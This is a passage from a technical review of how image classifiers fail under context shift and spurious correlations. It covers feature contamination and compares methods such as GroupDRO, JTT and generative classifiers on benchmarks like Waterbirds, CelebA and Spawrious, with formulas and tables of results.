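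Suppose the classifier also uses a shortcut of weight $w$, which adds $w$ while the training correlation holds and subtracts $w$ when it reverses. After a reversal, the error is $\Phi(w - 2)$. Now suppose that instead of a shortcut there are $k$ context features, and in the new context each of them adds 0.4 or subtracts it at random. Their effects average out to zero but increase the variance of the score by $0.16k$, so the error is about

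$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2}{\sqrt{1 + 0.16k}}\right).$$

| Change at test time | Error |
|---|---|
| A shortcut of weight 1 reverses | 16% |
| A shortcut of weight 3 reverses | 84% |
| 25 context features push at random | 19% |
| 100 context features push at random | 31% |

A reversed shortcut can push accuracy below chance, while an uninformative context only pushes it towards chance, with the error approaching 50% as $k$ grows. So which shift is worse depends on how strong the shortcut is and how many features the new context disturbs.

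*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on handwritten digits. Guessing would score 50%. ERM scored 30.9% when the correlation between colour and label changed, and 61.9% when the digits appeared at new angles.

*Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) analyses the difference between reversed and uninformative features in linear regression. In the simplest case, all the features are independent and vary equally. If the correct weights are $\beta$ in training and $\tilde\beta$ at test time, a model trained on unlimited data has a test error of $\lVert \beta - \tilde\beta \rVert^2$, and an untrained model that always predicts zero has an error of $\lVert \tilde\beta \rVert^2$. A feature with weight $b$ in training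 therefore adds $b^2$ to the trained model's error if it becomes uninformative, but $(2b)^2 = 4b^2$ if it reverses.

Suppose a share $q$ of the training signal comes from features that keep their weights. If the other features become uninformative, more training data improves test performance as long as $q$ is above 1/2. If they reverse, the same result implies that $q$ has to be above 3/4. Below these thresholds, more data makes the model worse.

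### No training signal for unseen values

When a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent, each example changes the weight on feature $x_j$ by an amount proportional to $x_j$. If $x_j$ is zero in every training image, the weight stays where it started, apart from any shrinkage due to regularisation. A network that never trained on snow therefore responds to it in a way that depends partly on its random starting weights and partly on features it learned for other purposes. This is why the context features in the constructed example shift the output in random directions. Training does set the weight on a shortcut, but in a direction that will be wrong if the correlation reverses.

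Two accounts of what a network does with such inputs seem to conflict. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) considers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. These networks divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function in each. No data constrain the network beyond the outermost regions, so it extends its linear function from the edge. For example, a network that fits $x^2$ closely between $-3$ and 3 has a slope of about 6 at the upper edge. If it continues in a straight line, it will predict roughly 27 at $x = 6$, where the correct value is 36. The error grows without limit further out, and the paper uses this to explain predictions that are confident and badly wrong.

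Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency in networks for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards the best constant guess, meaning the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network couldn't see its input. For a classifier, this is just the share of each class in the training set. The trend held across eight datasets, and Kang and colleagues traced it to two causes:

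- The network's weights respond mainly to the directions in which training inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the layers.
- With less signal from the input, the constants built into each layer dominate the output. In a trained network, these constants alone give something close to the best constant guess.

The two accounts may describe different kinds of unfamiliar input. Moving from $x = 3$ to $x = 6$ continues in a direction that training covered. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph of a new setting probably differs from the training photographs more in direction than in size.

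Kang and colleagues' result suggests that accuracy should drift towards chance in very unfamiliar settings, but it concerns the network's output probabilities. If a new context halved every class's score, the network would be less confident but still give the same answer. Some of the shifts they tested, such as added noise, also damaged the object, and they found exceptions to the result, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

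A lack of training signal doesn't fully separate context shift from a broken shortcut either, because a perfect correlation, as with the stars and moons, also leaves the network without evidence about which feature is core. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) makes the general point that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ on which feature is stable. The explanation works better when the correlation has exceptions. Even a few outdoor cats in the training data are evidence against the shortcut, but adding more of them would never show the network a ship's deck. Varied training data can still teach a network that a whole type of feature is irrelevant, as seems to have happened when Madan and colleagues trained on four sets of materials instead of one.

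### Many features at once

Methods that balance groups of examples need a label for each attribute. With two classes, $k$ binary attributes produce $2^{k+1}$ groups. Ten attributes produce 2,048, so a training set the size of Waterbirds would have between two and three images per group on average. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group labels are rarely available in practice and that labelling by hand quickly becomes infeasible as datasets grow. An automatic labelling method tested in the study was much less accurate on some datasets than on others.

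One alternative is to edit the images, such as by replacing the background or removing a watermark. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. In UrbanCars, networks trained to ignore the background relied more on the object beside the car. Nobody can yet predict such effects well. *MiMu* (2025) reports a case where performance with a strong and a weak shortcut together fell between performance with either one alone, and suggests that the weak shortcut may have reduced reliance on the strong one.

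Kaur and colleagues show that different attributes can also need contradictory treatment. Many methods try to make the network's internal representation independent of an attribute such as location. This works if the attribute is unrelated to the label. But when most indoor animals in a dataset are cats, indoor photographs contain more cat shapes, so a representation that looks the same indoors and outdoors has to discard some information about shape. It is better to compare indoor cats with outdoor cats and indoor dogs with outdoor dogs. However, that comparison is wrong if a hidden common cause produces the correlation between attribute and label. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint of this kind works for every shift.

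They also combined new colours and new angles in one test. Their method, which needs to know how each attribute relates to the label, scored 70.4% on the colour shift alone and 54.1% on both shifts. ERM scored 30.9% and 25.2%. Adding new angles lowered the score by about 16 points when the network mostly avoided the colour shortcut, and by about 6 when it didn't. This supports the suspicion that Jeon and colleagues found little extra harm from additional shifts because a shortcut had already caused most of the loss in accuracy.

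Most of this explains why context shift is hard to fix, not why it causes more errors. But features that move together can also raise the error directly. In the constructed example, 25 independent context features gave an error of 19%, because their pushes mostly cancelled out. If they fall into five groups of five, and the features in each group always push the same way as each other, the error is about 34%. If all 25 push together, they add or subtract 10, and the error is 50%. Real contexts are probably somewhere in between, since a snowfield changes the colour, brightness and texture of the ground at once.

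### Feature contamination

*Feature Contamination* identifies a way for networks to fail in a new context even if nothing in the old context predicted the label. In its model, each input is a sum of core and background features:

$$x = y \sum_{j \in \text{core}} z_j m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j m_j.$$

Each $m_j$ is a separate direction in the input space, and $z_j$ is the strength of that feature. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ (cat or dog, say) and flips the core features but not the background. In training, every $z_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the label. At test time, the background strengths lie between $-1$ and 0 instead. The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network,

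$$h(x) = \sum_k a_k\, \text{ReLU}(\langle w_k, x \rangle).$$

Each neuron $k$ measures how well the input matches its weights $w_k$, and is active only if the match is positive. An active neuron pushes the output toward "cat" if $a_k$ is positive and toward "dog" if $a_k$ is negative. Training changes $w_k$ but leaves $a_k$ fixed.

It seems that the background should cancel out, since it is the same for cats and dogs. To see why it doesn't, write $c$ for the core part of an input and $b$ for the background part, so that a cat is $c + b$ and a dog is $-c + b$. Take a neuron that votes for "cat". Whenever it is active on an example that the network hasn't yet classified by a wide enough margin, gradient descent adds a multiple of the input to its weights for a cat and subtracts one for a dog:

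- If the neuron is active for both animals, the cat adds $c + b$ and the dog adds $-(-c + b) = c - b$. The total is $2c$, and the background has gone.
- If the neuron is active only for cats, the total is $c + b$, and the neuron learns the background along with the core feature.

Training leads to the second case because each update makes the neuron respond more to cats and less to dogs. The paper proves that many neurons become active for nearly all of one class and almost none of the other. Their total background weight is then comparable to their total core weight, up to logarithmic factors, despite a penalty on large weights. Replacing the ReLU with a linear function keeps every neuron active, and the background weights stay close to zero.

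In a constructed example, the "cat" neuron has weight 1 on the core feature and 0.5 on the background, and the "dog" neuron has weights $-1$ and 0.5. For a cat with both features at strength 1, the "cat" neuron outputs 1.5 and the "dog" neuron outputs 0, so the score is 1.5. If the background changes to $-1$, the score drops to 0.5. At $-2$ both neurons output 0 and the network can only guess. Scores for dogs shrink towards zero in the same way. Contamination therefore weakens the evidence for the correct answer without creating evidence for the wrong one, which again pushes accuracy towards chance but not below it.

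The proof shows that the test loss is large, but this doesn't have to mean many errors. Under the hinge loss it uses, $\max(1 - y\,h(x), 0)$, a cat with a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 even though the network classifies it correctly. The mechanism also depends on the background features having a non-zero average in training, since otherwise the $b$ terms from different cats would cancel. The test shift is also severe, because it reverses the sign of every background feature. Simulations still support the basic effect. With 32 core and 32 background features, the training loss of a ReLU network quickly approached zero while its test loss stayed high. Background features also built up with three other non-linear functions.

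### A student that matched its teacher only on familiar images

The paper's main experiment on real images trained student networks to copy a good representation from teacher networks. The teachers were CLIP models, which are unusually robust to distribution shift. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher but started from random weights, and learned to reproduce the list of numbers its teacher computed for each ImageNet photograph. The experimenters then froze both networks, fitted a linear classifier to each one's output using ImageNet, and tested the classifiers on ImageNet and on five shifted versions of it, including sketches, other renditions and unusual photographs.

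| Model | ImageNet, teacher | ImageNet, student | Shifted average, teacher | Shifted average, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |

The four ResNet students came within 0.6 points of their teachers on ImageNet but scored 8 to 12 points below them on the shifted images. They still did better under shift than networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way, and closed about half of the robustness gap. The transformer's larger gap is harder to interpret because that student was also worse than its teacher on ImageNet. The same problem affects the results on wildlife-camera images and on DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles.

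*Feature Contamination* argues that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, because any in the teacher's representation should affect both teacher and student. I don't find this argument convincing for the student's encoder.

The ResNet-50 student was only 1 point behind its teacher on new photographs collected to match ImageNet, but 11 points behind on sketches and 13 behind on other renditions. Contamination could explain this gap. The teacher may detect a dog by its shape while the student reproduces the same numbers partly from the grass around it, and the difference would seldom show on ImageNet photographs. A lack of training signal could also explain the gap, because the student copied its teacher only on photographs, so nothing determined what it would do with a sketch. The experiment shows that a good target for the representation isn't enough, but it doesn't establish contamination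 as the reason.

Some more direct evidence comes from deep networks. When the experimenters put a red border, unrelated to the label, around small photographs, a network trained on them learned visibly redder features. Neurons in trained networks responded much more strongly to some classes than to others, as the theory requires, and they were less selective on shifted images. This drop in selectivity is consistent with Bersch and colleagues' finding that fewer image patches identified the object as backgrounds became more dissimilar.

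The paper conjectures that diverse pretraining helps by keeping irrelevant features separate, without removing them. On PACS, a CLIP ResNet-50 was more accurate than an ERM network on the unseen sketches (85.7% against 76.5%), and its representation also kept more accessible information about image style. A linear classifier could tell photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches apart with an error of 0.19% using the CLIP model's representation and 1.02% using the ERM network's.

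### The cost of discarding context

Even an ideal network would lose accuracy in some new contexts, because context can be real evidence. If there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, 88% of indoor animals are cats, and shape and location provide independent evidence, then being indoors adds $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$ to the log-odds of "cat". A clearly visible outdoor cat might get 5 from its shape and $-2$ from its location, so the network would still classify it correctly. A blurred indoor cat might get only 0.3 from its shape, so most of the evidence would come from its location. On a ship's deck, location should add nothing, and the network would do little better than guessing on the blurred cat.

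In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether networks that ignore misleading backgrounds can still use helpful ones. They pasted objects from ten classes onto coloured backgrounds or natural scenes, and matched each class with one background in most training images. They then tested the networks on clear objects with random backgrounds, and on blurred or otherwise corrupted objects with their usual backgrounds.

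Across 170 networks per dataset, those that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of $-0.938$ for coloured backgrounds and $-0.877$ for scenes. With coloured backgrounds, ERM scored 29.1% on random pairings and 95.2% on corrupted objects, while the best existing method scored 41.1% and 92.7%.

The trade-off is partly built into the tests. In the corrupted-object test the background always matched the class, so a network that ignored the objects could have scored 100%. Ying and colleagues also found that networks can have both abilities to some extent. Networks did better on average across the tests if they represented objects and backgrounds in separate directions and gave the background a small but non-zero weight. When the team rotated the two sets of directions towards each other in networks trained on scenes, accuracy fell on random pairings and rose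 on corrupted objects. Training on extra images with random backgrounds, and on backgrounds alone, raised accuracy on scenes slightly, from 35.4% to 36.8% on random pairings and from 71.9% to 73.9% on corrupted objects.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, try to keep both abilities by classifying the image twice. Their method, RCOR, works as follows:

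1. A detector proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each box $k$ a score $w_k$ for how much it looks like an object of any kind.
2. A classifier labels each cropped box with confidence $p_k$, and labels the whole image with confidence $p_F$.
3. RCOR picks the crop with the highest $w_k p_k$. It uses that crop's label if $w_k p_k > w_1 p_F$, where $w_1$ is the highest box score, and otherwise uses the label for the whole image.

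The table shows the accuracy of a ConvNeXt network in per cent. The team also trained the network on crops from Spawrious, a set of generated dog images whose backgrounds change between training and test.

| Test set | Whole image | Crop only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Hard ImageNet (objects strongly tied to backgrounds) | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
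| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 |
| Spawrious | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

Discarding the context lowered the score on Hard ImageNet by 5 points, and RCOR recovered all 5. For SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text, cropping lowered the score on the same dataset by 17 points, and RCOR recovered all but 1.3. Janouskova and colleagues attribute some of the losses to the detector finding the wrong object, so these figures overstate the value of context itself.

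The gains from cropping are also hard to attribute to removing the background alone, because a crop enlarges the object too. On ObjectNet, cropping to the centre scored 37.5%, almost as much as RCOR. On animals with rare backgrounds, the centre crop gained 5.1 points, compared with 6.1 for RCOR. Combining two predictions often improves accuracy by itself, which may also explain some of the gain.

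RCOR kept nearly all of the benefit of cropping on rare backgrounds but lost 11 points of that benefit on Spawrious. This is probably because a network following a broken shortcut stays confident, so RCOR often chooses the network's label for the whole image. If confidence falls in unfamiliar settings, as Kang and colleagues found, a rule based on confidence should work better in new contexts than when correlations are reversed.

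A network should sometimes rely on a cue in one context and ignore it in another. The main example in *Contextual Reliability* is a self-driving car next to another car that brakes. On an open road, the other driver may just be turning, and braking in response could cause a collision. At a pedestrian crossing, the other driver may have seen someone whom the self-driving car can't detect. A network that always copied the neighbouring car, or always ignored it, would therefore be dangerous in one of these contexts.

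The paper's method learns which features matter in each context from marks that people make on a small part of the training data. This improved results by about 15% in control tasks, 6% in image classification and 5% in forecasting real traffic. But every context in these tests also occurred in training, whereas in a new context nobody has marked which features matter.

### Is context shift just many broken shortcuts?

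A sceptic could say that a context is just a bundle of features that correlated with the label in training, and that a new context breaks many of those correlations at once. The constructed example is compatible with this view. If the 25 context features got their weights by predicting the label in training, they are weak shortcuts that fail in the new context.

Much of the evidence from photographs fits this explanation. In MetaShift, dogs pictured with shelves were probably hard to classify because models had learned to associate indoor settings with cats. The disproportionate harm from two misleading cues in UrbanCars also fits.

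The sceptic's view is harder to reconcile with results on features that never predicted the label. These include the background features in the simulations of contamination, the angles of Kaur and colleagues' digits, and the materials in Madan and colleagues' rooms. But angles and materials aren't purely context, and the simulated networks had only two layers, so the view remains plausible for ordinary photographs.

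Error rates alone can't settle the question. In the constructed example, if a new context halves the core feature's contribution from 2 to 1, the error is 16%, exactly the same as when a shortcut of weight 1 reverses. Three other measurements would help:

- **Training without the correlation.** Train a network on images where context and label are independent, then change the context but not the objects. If broken shortcuts are the whole story, accuracy should hold up. If networks absorb irrelevant features, it should still fall.
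- **Scores on individual images.** Broken shortcuts should lower the score for the correct class mainly where the surroundings suggest the wrong answer. A weakened core feature should lower it everywhere.
- **Retraining the last layer.** Deep feature reweighting on labelled images from the new context should restore most of the accuracy if the object's features are intact and merely outweighed. It should help much less if those features have faded.

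The retraining test needs a control with known shortcuts and familiar contexts, because reweighting left a large gap in UrbanCars even though both misleading cues had appeared in training.

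## Do methods designed against spurious correlations beat empirical risk minimisation?

Methods designed against spurious correlations beat empirical risk minimisation when the correlation fails in some of the training images and someone has labelled enough images to show where it fails. On the two most widely used datasets, worst-group accuracy then rises by 28 and 41 percentage points. Without those labels the gain is usually smaller, and it almost disappears when the test set contains attributes that were missing from training.

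### Waterbirds and CelebA

The two datasets are Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds and CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs. The table gives the sizes of their groups.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Waterbird or landbird | Blond or not blond |
| Spuriously correlated attribute | Water or land background | Gender |
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Largest group | 3,498 (73.0%) | 71,629 (44.0%) |
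| Smallest group | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| Images with the rarer label | 23% | 15% |

Both datasets have a rare label as well as a rare group. A method can therefore raise worst-group accuracy partly by correcting for the rare label, without doing anything about the shortcut.

### GroupDRO

Every image counts equally in ERM, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the average. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of the worst group instead:

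$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. The training procedure keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from some group $g$ and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
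3. Change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

If one group's loss stays 1 higher than the others' and $\eta_q = 0.01$, its weight grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$ relative to theirs after 100 updates per group.

GroupDRO minimises the worst group's loss, which is equivalent to minimising the worst loss over all mixtures of the training groups. It therefore trains a network for any change in the proportions of the four groups, including a complete reversal of the correlation. No mixture of these groups includes a waterbird on an airport runway, so the objective does not cover such images.

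GroupDRO can also fail if the network fits its training data too well. A large network can classify every training image correctly, which leaves every group's loss close to zero and little to rebalance. With ordinary settings, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as ERM's, although on Waterbirds it was higher than ERM's (76.9% against 60.0%). A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the networks from fitting every training image. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA then rose to 86.7%, while ERM's dropped to 37.8% because fitting the other groups well meant fitting the smallest one poorly.

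Sagawa and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of sampling every group equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after tuning. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction.

| | ERM | Equal sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

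On the two image datasets, sampling the groups equally achieved most of GroupDRO's gain, so knowing the groups mattered more than the objective. Equal sampling failed on MultiNLI, where the network fitted the other groups poorly. GroupDRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a network's own mistakes as a substitute. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

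1. Train a network by ERM for a limited time and collect the set $E$ of training images that it misclassifies.
2. Train a new network in which each image in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times, so that the loss is

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

After a short training run, a network correctly classifies most images that follow the shortcut, so $E$, the set of images it gets wrong, contains many of the exceptions. On Waterbirds, $E$ included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of $E$ but only 1.2% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

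JTT needs no group labels for training, but it does need them for model selection. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first stage and the value of $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT scored 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, worse than ERM networks tuned with group labels. But the labelled set can be small, since JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images.

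Part of the gain came from the rare label. Waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common in $E$ as in the training set, even though the shortcut classifies them correctly. Removing them from $E$ lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

### Do the gains carry over to unseen attributes?

SubpopBench is the broadest test of this question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes, and trained over 10,000 models. They describe an image $x$ by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, and use Bayes' rule to write the probability of a label as

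$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The factors are the evidence from the core features, the extra evidence from the attribute, and how common the label is. In a spurious correlation, the attribute provides extra evidence in training but none at test time:

$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p_{\text{train}}(a \mid x_{\text{core}}), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = p_{\text{test}}(a \mid x_{\text{core}}).$$

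In attribute generalisation, some values of $a$ never occur in training:

$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) > 0.$$

In training, the middle factor for such a value is zero divided by zero, as with the ship's deck. The other two shifts are class imbalance, where some labels are rare in training, and attribute imbalance, where some attributes are rare.

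The definition of spurious correlation fails when the core features fully determine the label, as a bird's body does in Waterbirds, because adding $y$ to $x_{\text{core}}$ then adds no information and the first inequality can't hold. The definition makes more sense if $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for what a network has extracted from the bird. In practice, Yang and colleagues measured the correlation by the mutual information between attribute and label, which avoids the problem.

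The main results come from the hardest setting, with no attribute labels in training or validation. Without these labels, GroupDRO treats each class as a group, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) balances only the classes when it retrains the last layer. CRT also retrains the last layer on balanced classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first three datasets test spurious correlations and the last three test attribute generalisation.

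| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 82.1 | 76.8 | 35.0 | 27.7 |
| GroupDRO | 73.1 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 30.6 | 28.3 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 | 38.0 | 26.3 |
| CRT | 76.3 | 69.6 | 83.1 | 78.2 | 33.3 | 31.1 |

JTT no longer showed the large gains it had in 2021, and on CelebA it did worse than ERM. The methods that retrain the last layer did best overall. To find out why, Yang and colleagues rebalanced the training data separately for the feature-extracting layers and for the last layer, then averaged the change in worst-group accuracy across the datasets for each kind of shift.

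| Part of the network trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-extracting layers | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Rebalancing the last layer helped a lot with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but it did not help with attributes that were rare or missing in training.

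Even the 8.1 points may overstate the progress against shortcuts. Without attribute labels, a method can balance only the classes, so part of the gain may come from correcting class imbalance. Waterbirds and CelebA both have a rare class. MetaShift, which contains images of cats and dogs, is the only spurious-correlation dataset in the benchmark without marked class imbalance, and the best method beat ERM by just 3 points on it.

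The evidence on attribute generalisation has weaknesses. In Living17, some kinds of each animal are left out of training, so the animal changes as well as any context. ImageNetBG uses the altered backgrounds from Xiao and colleagues' experiments, many of which are familiar scenes behind the wrong object. NICO++ comes closest to a test of new contexts, but its 60 classes and 6 contexts make 360 groups, some with very few test images. Two methods got exactly 33.3% on the worst group in every run, which suggests that this group is tiny. A gain of several points could easily go undetected on NICO++, though probably not one as large as DFR's 20 points on Waterbirds.

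### Choosing a model without group labels

JTT's results show that performance can depend heavily on the rule for choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints. Yang and colleagues compared several rules that need no group labels with an ideal rule that always picks the model with the best worst-group test accuracy. Choosing by overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group test accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal rule's on average over six datasets, and 30.9 points below it on one collection of chest X-rays. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class reduced the average gap to 1.8 points.

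Worst-class accuracy is a good guide for choosing a model when the worst group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA, because a model that fails on blond men will also tend to have low accuracy on blond people in general. Choosing by it should help less when a shortcut harms both classes equally, as with indoor dogs and outdoor cats. The results on MetaShift fit this, since choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 1.5 points there and choosing by overall accuracy lost 1.9.

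Higher worst-group accuracy can also make predictions less trustworthy. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, and Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model detects 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so its worst-class accuracy is 50% and its precision is 71%. A rebalanced model detects 80 of them but raises 200 false alarms, so its worst-class accuracy rises to 78% but its precision falls to 29%. Whether the second model is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

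### Spawrious

By 2023, GroupDRO was scoring above 90% on Waterbirds, which left little room for improvement. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built a harder test, *Spawrious*, from 152,064 generated images of four dog breeds in six settings. Each version has two training domains.

In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background in 97% of images in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining images use a background that all four breeds share. At test time, each breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training, except for corgis in the medium version, which appear on snow, a background absent from training. In the many-to-many versions, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. At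 test time, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

A network can then use the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose within it. This rule would fit every training image, since none shows a bulldog on a mountain, but it would misclassify every test image.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50. CORAL and CausIRL train the network to produce features with similar distributions in the two domains.

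| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| GroupDRO | 77.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 67.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| CORAL | 79.7 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 77.5 |
| CausIRL | 80.4 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 77.2 |

No method reached 70% accuracy on the medium or hard many-to-many version, although all scored 98–99% on new images that resembled the training set. GroupDRO gained only 2.4 points on average, compared with 28 on Waterbirds. Its groups here were the two training domains rather than combinations of breed and background. The shortcut works well in both domains, so reducing the loss in the worse one does little to reduce the network's reliance on it.

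These figures probably overstate the alternatives' advantage over ERM somewhat, because Lynch and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels according to how badly ERM did. A version that happened to be unusually hard for ERM was therefore more likely to be labelled hard. The advantage also depends on the network. With the smaller ResNet-18, IRM scored 2.5 points below ERM on average.

### ERM with a larger learning rate

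Methods designed against spurious correlations may appear to beat ERM partly because ERM was poorly tuned. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied only ERM's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They trained networks on digits and small photographs with an added shortcut that failed in 2.5% or 10% of training images. Accuracy on test images without the correlation rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. They found the same pattern with a vision transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds.

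Their explanation is that a large learning rate makes the network confident early, while it is still following the shortcut. Suppose it gives the shortcut's answer a score of $k$. The usual logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-k})$ on images that follow the shortcut and $\ln(1 + e^{k})$ on the exceptions. If 2.5% of the images are exceptions, they account for about 10% of the total loss at $k = 1$ and 95% at $k = 5$. Confident mistakes therefore give the exceptions more weight, much as JTT's reweighting does, but without a second training run. In the experiments, the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training strongly predicted final accuracy.

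Barsbey and colleagues found that adjusting the learning rate worked as well as or better than adjusting other settings, such as batch size and penalties on large weights. But their main comparison did not include GroupDRO or JTT, and they rescaled each experiment's results before plotting them, so the plots show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. The mechanism also requires training data that contains exceptions to the spurious correlation.

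Tuning affects published ERM scores. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ERM network scored 6.7% on its worst group when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, and 21.3% when they used a strong penalty on large weights. Apart from those two runs, the ERM baselines of Sagawa, Liu, Izmailov, Yang, Kirichenko and their colleagues range from 60.0% to 74.9%. That 14.9-point spread is about as large as JTT's original gain of 14 points.

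### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers learn the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, which is how probable the image would be if the label were $y$, and then picks the label with the highest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, did this for images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. To classify an image, they add noise to it, have the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and pick the label that gives the smallest error.

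An ordinary classifier can stop learning from an image of a waterbird on water once it can label the image correctly from the background. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for Camelyon17, where it gives accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital. CivilComments tests how well networks detect toxic comments, and FMoW tests them on satellite images from later years than the training images. All the networks were trained from scratch and selected without group labels.

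| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Balanced classes | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 42.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 78.3 | 90.8 |

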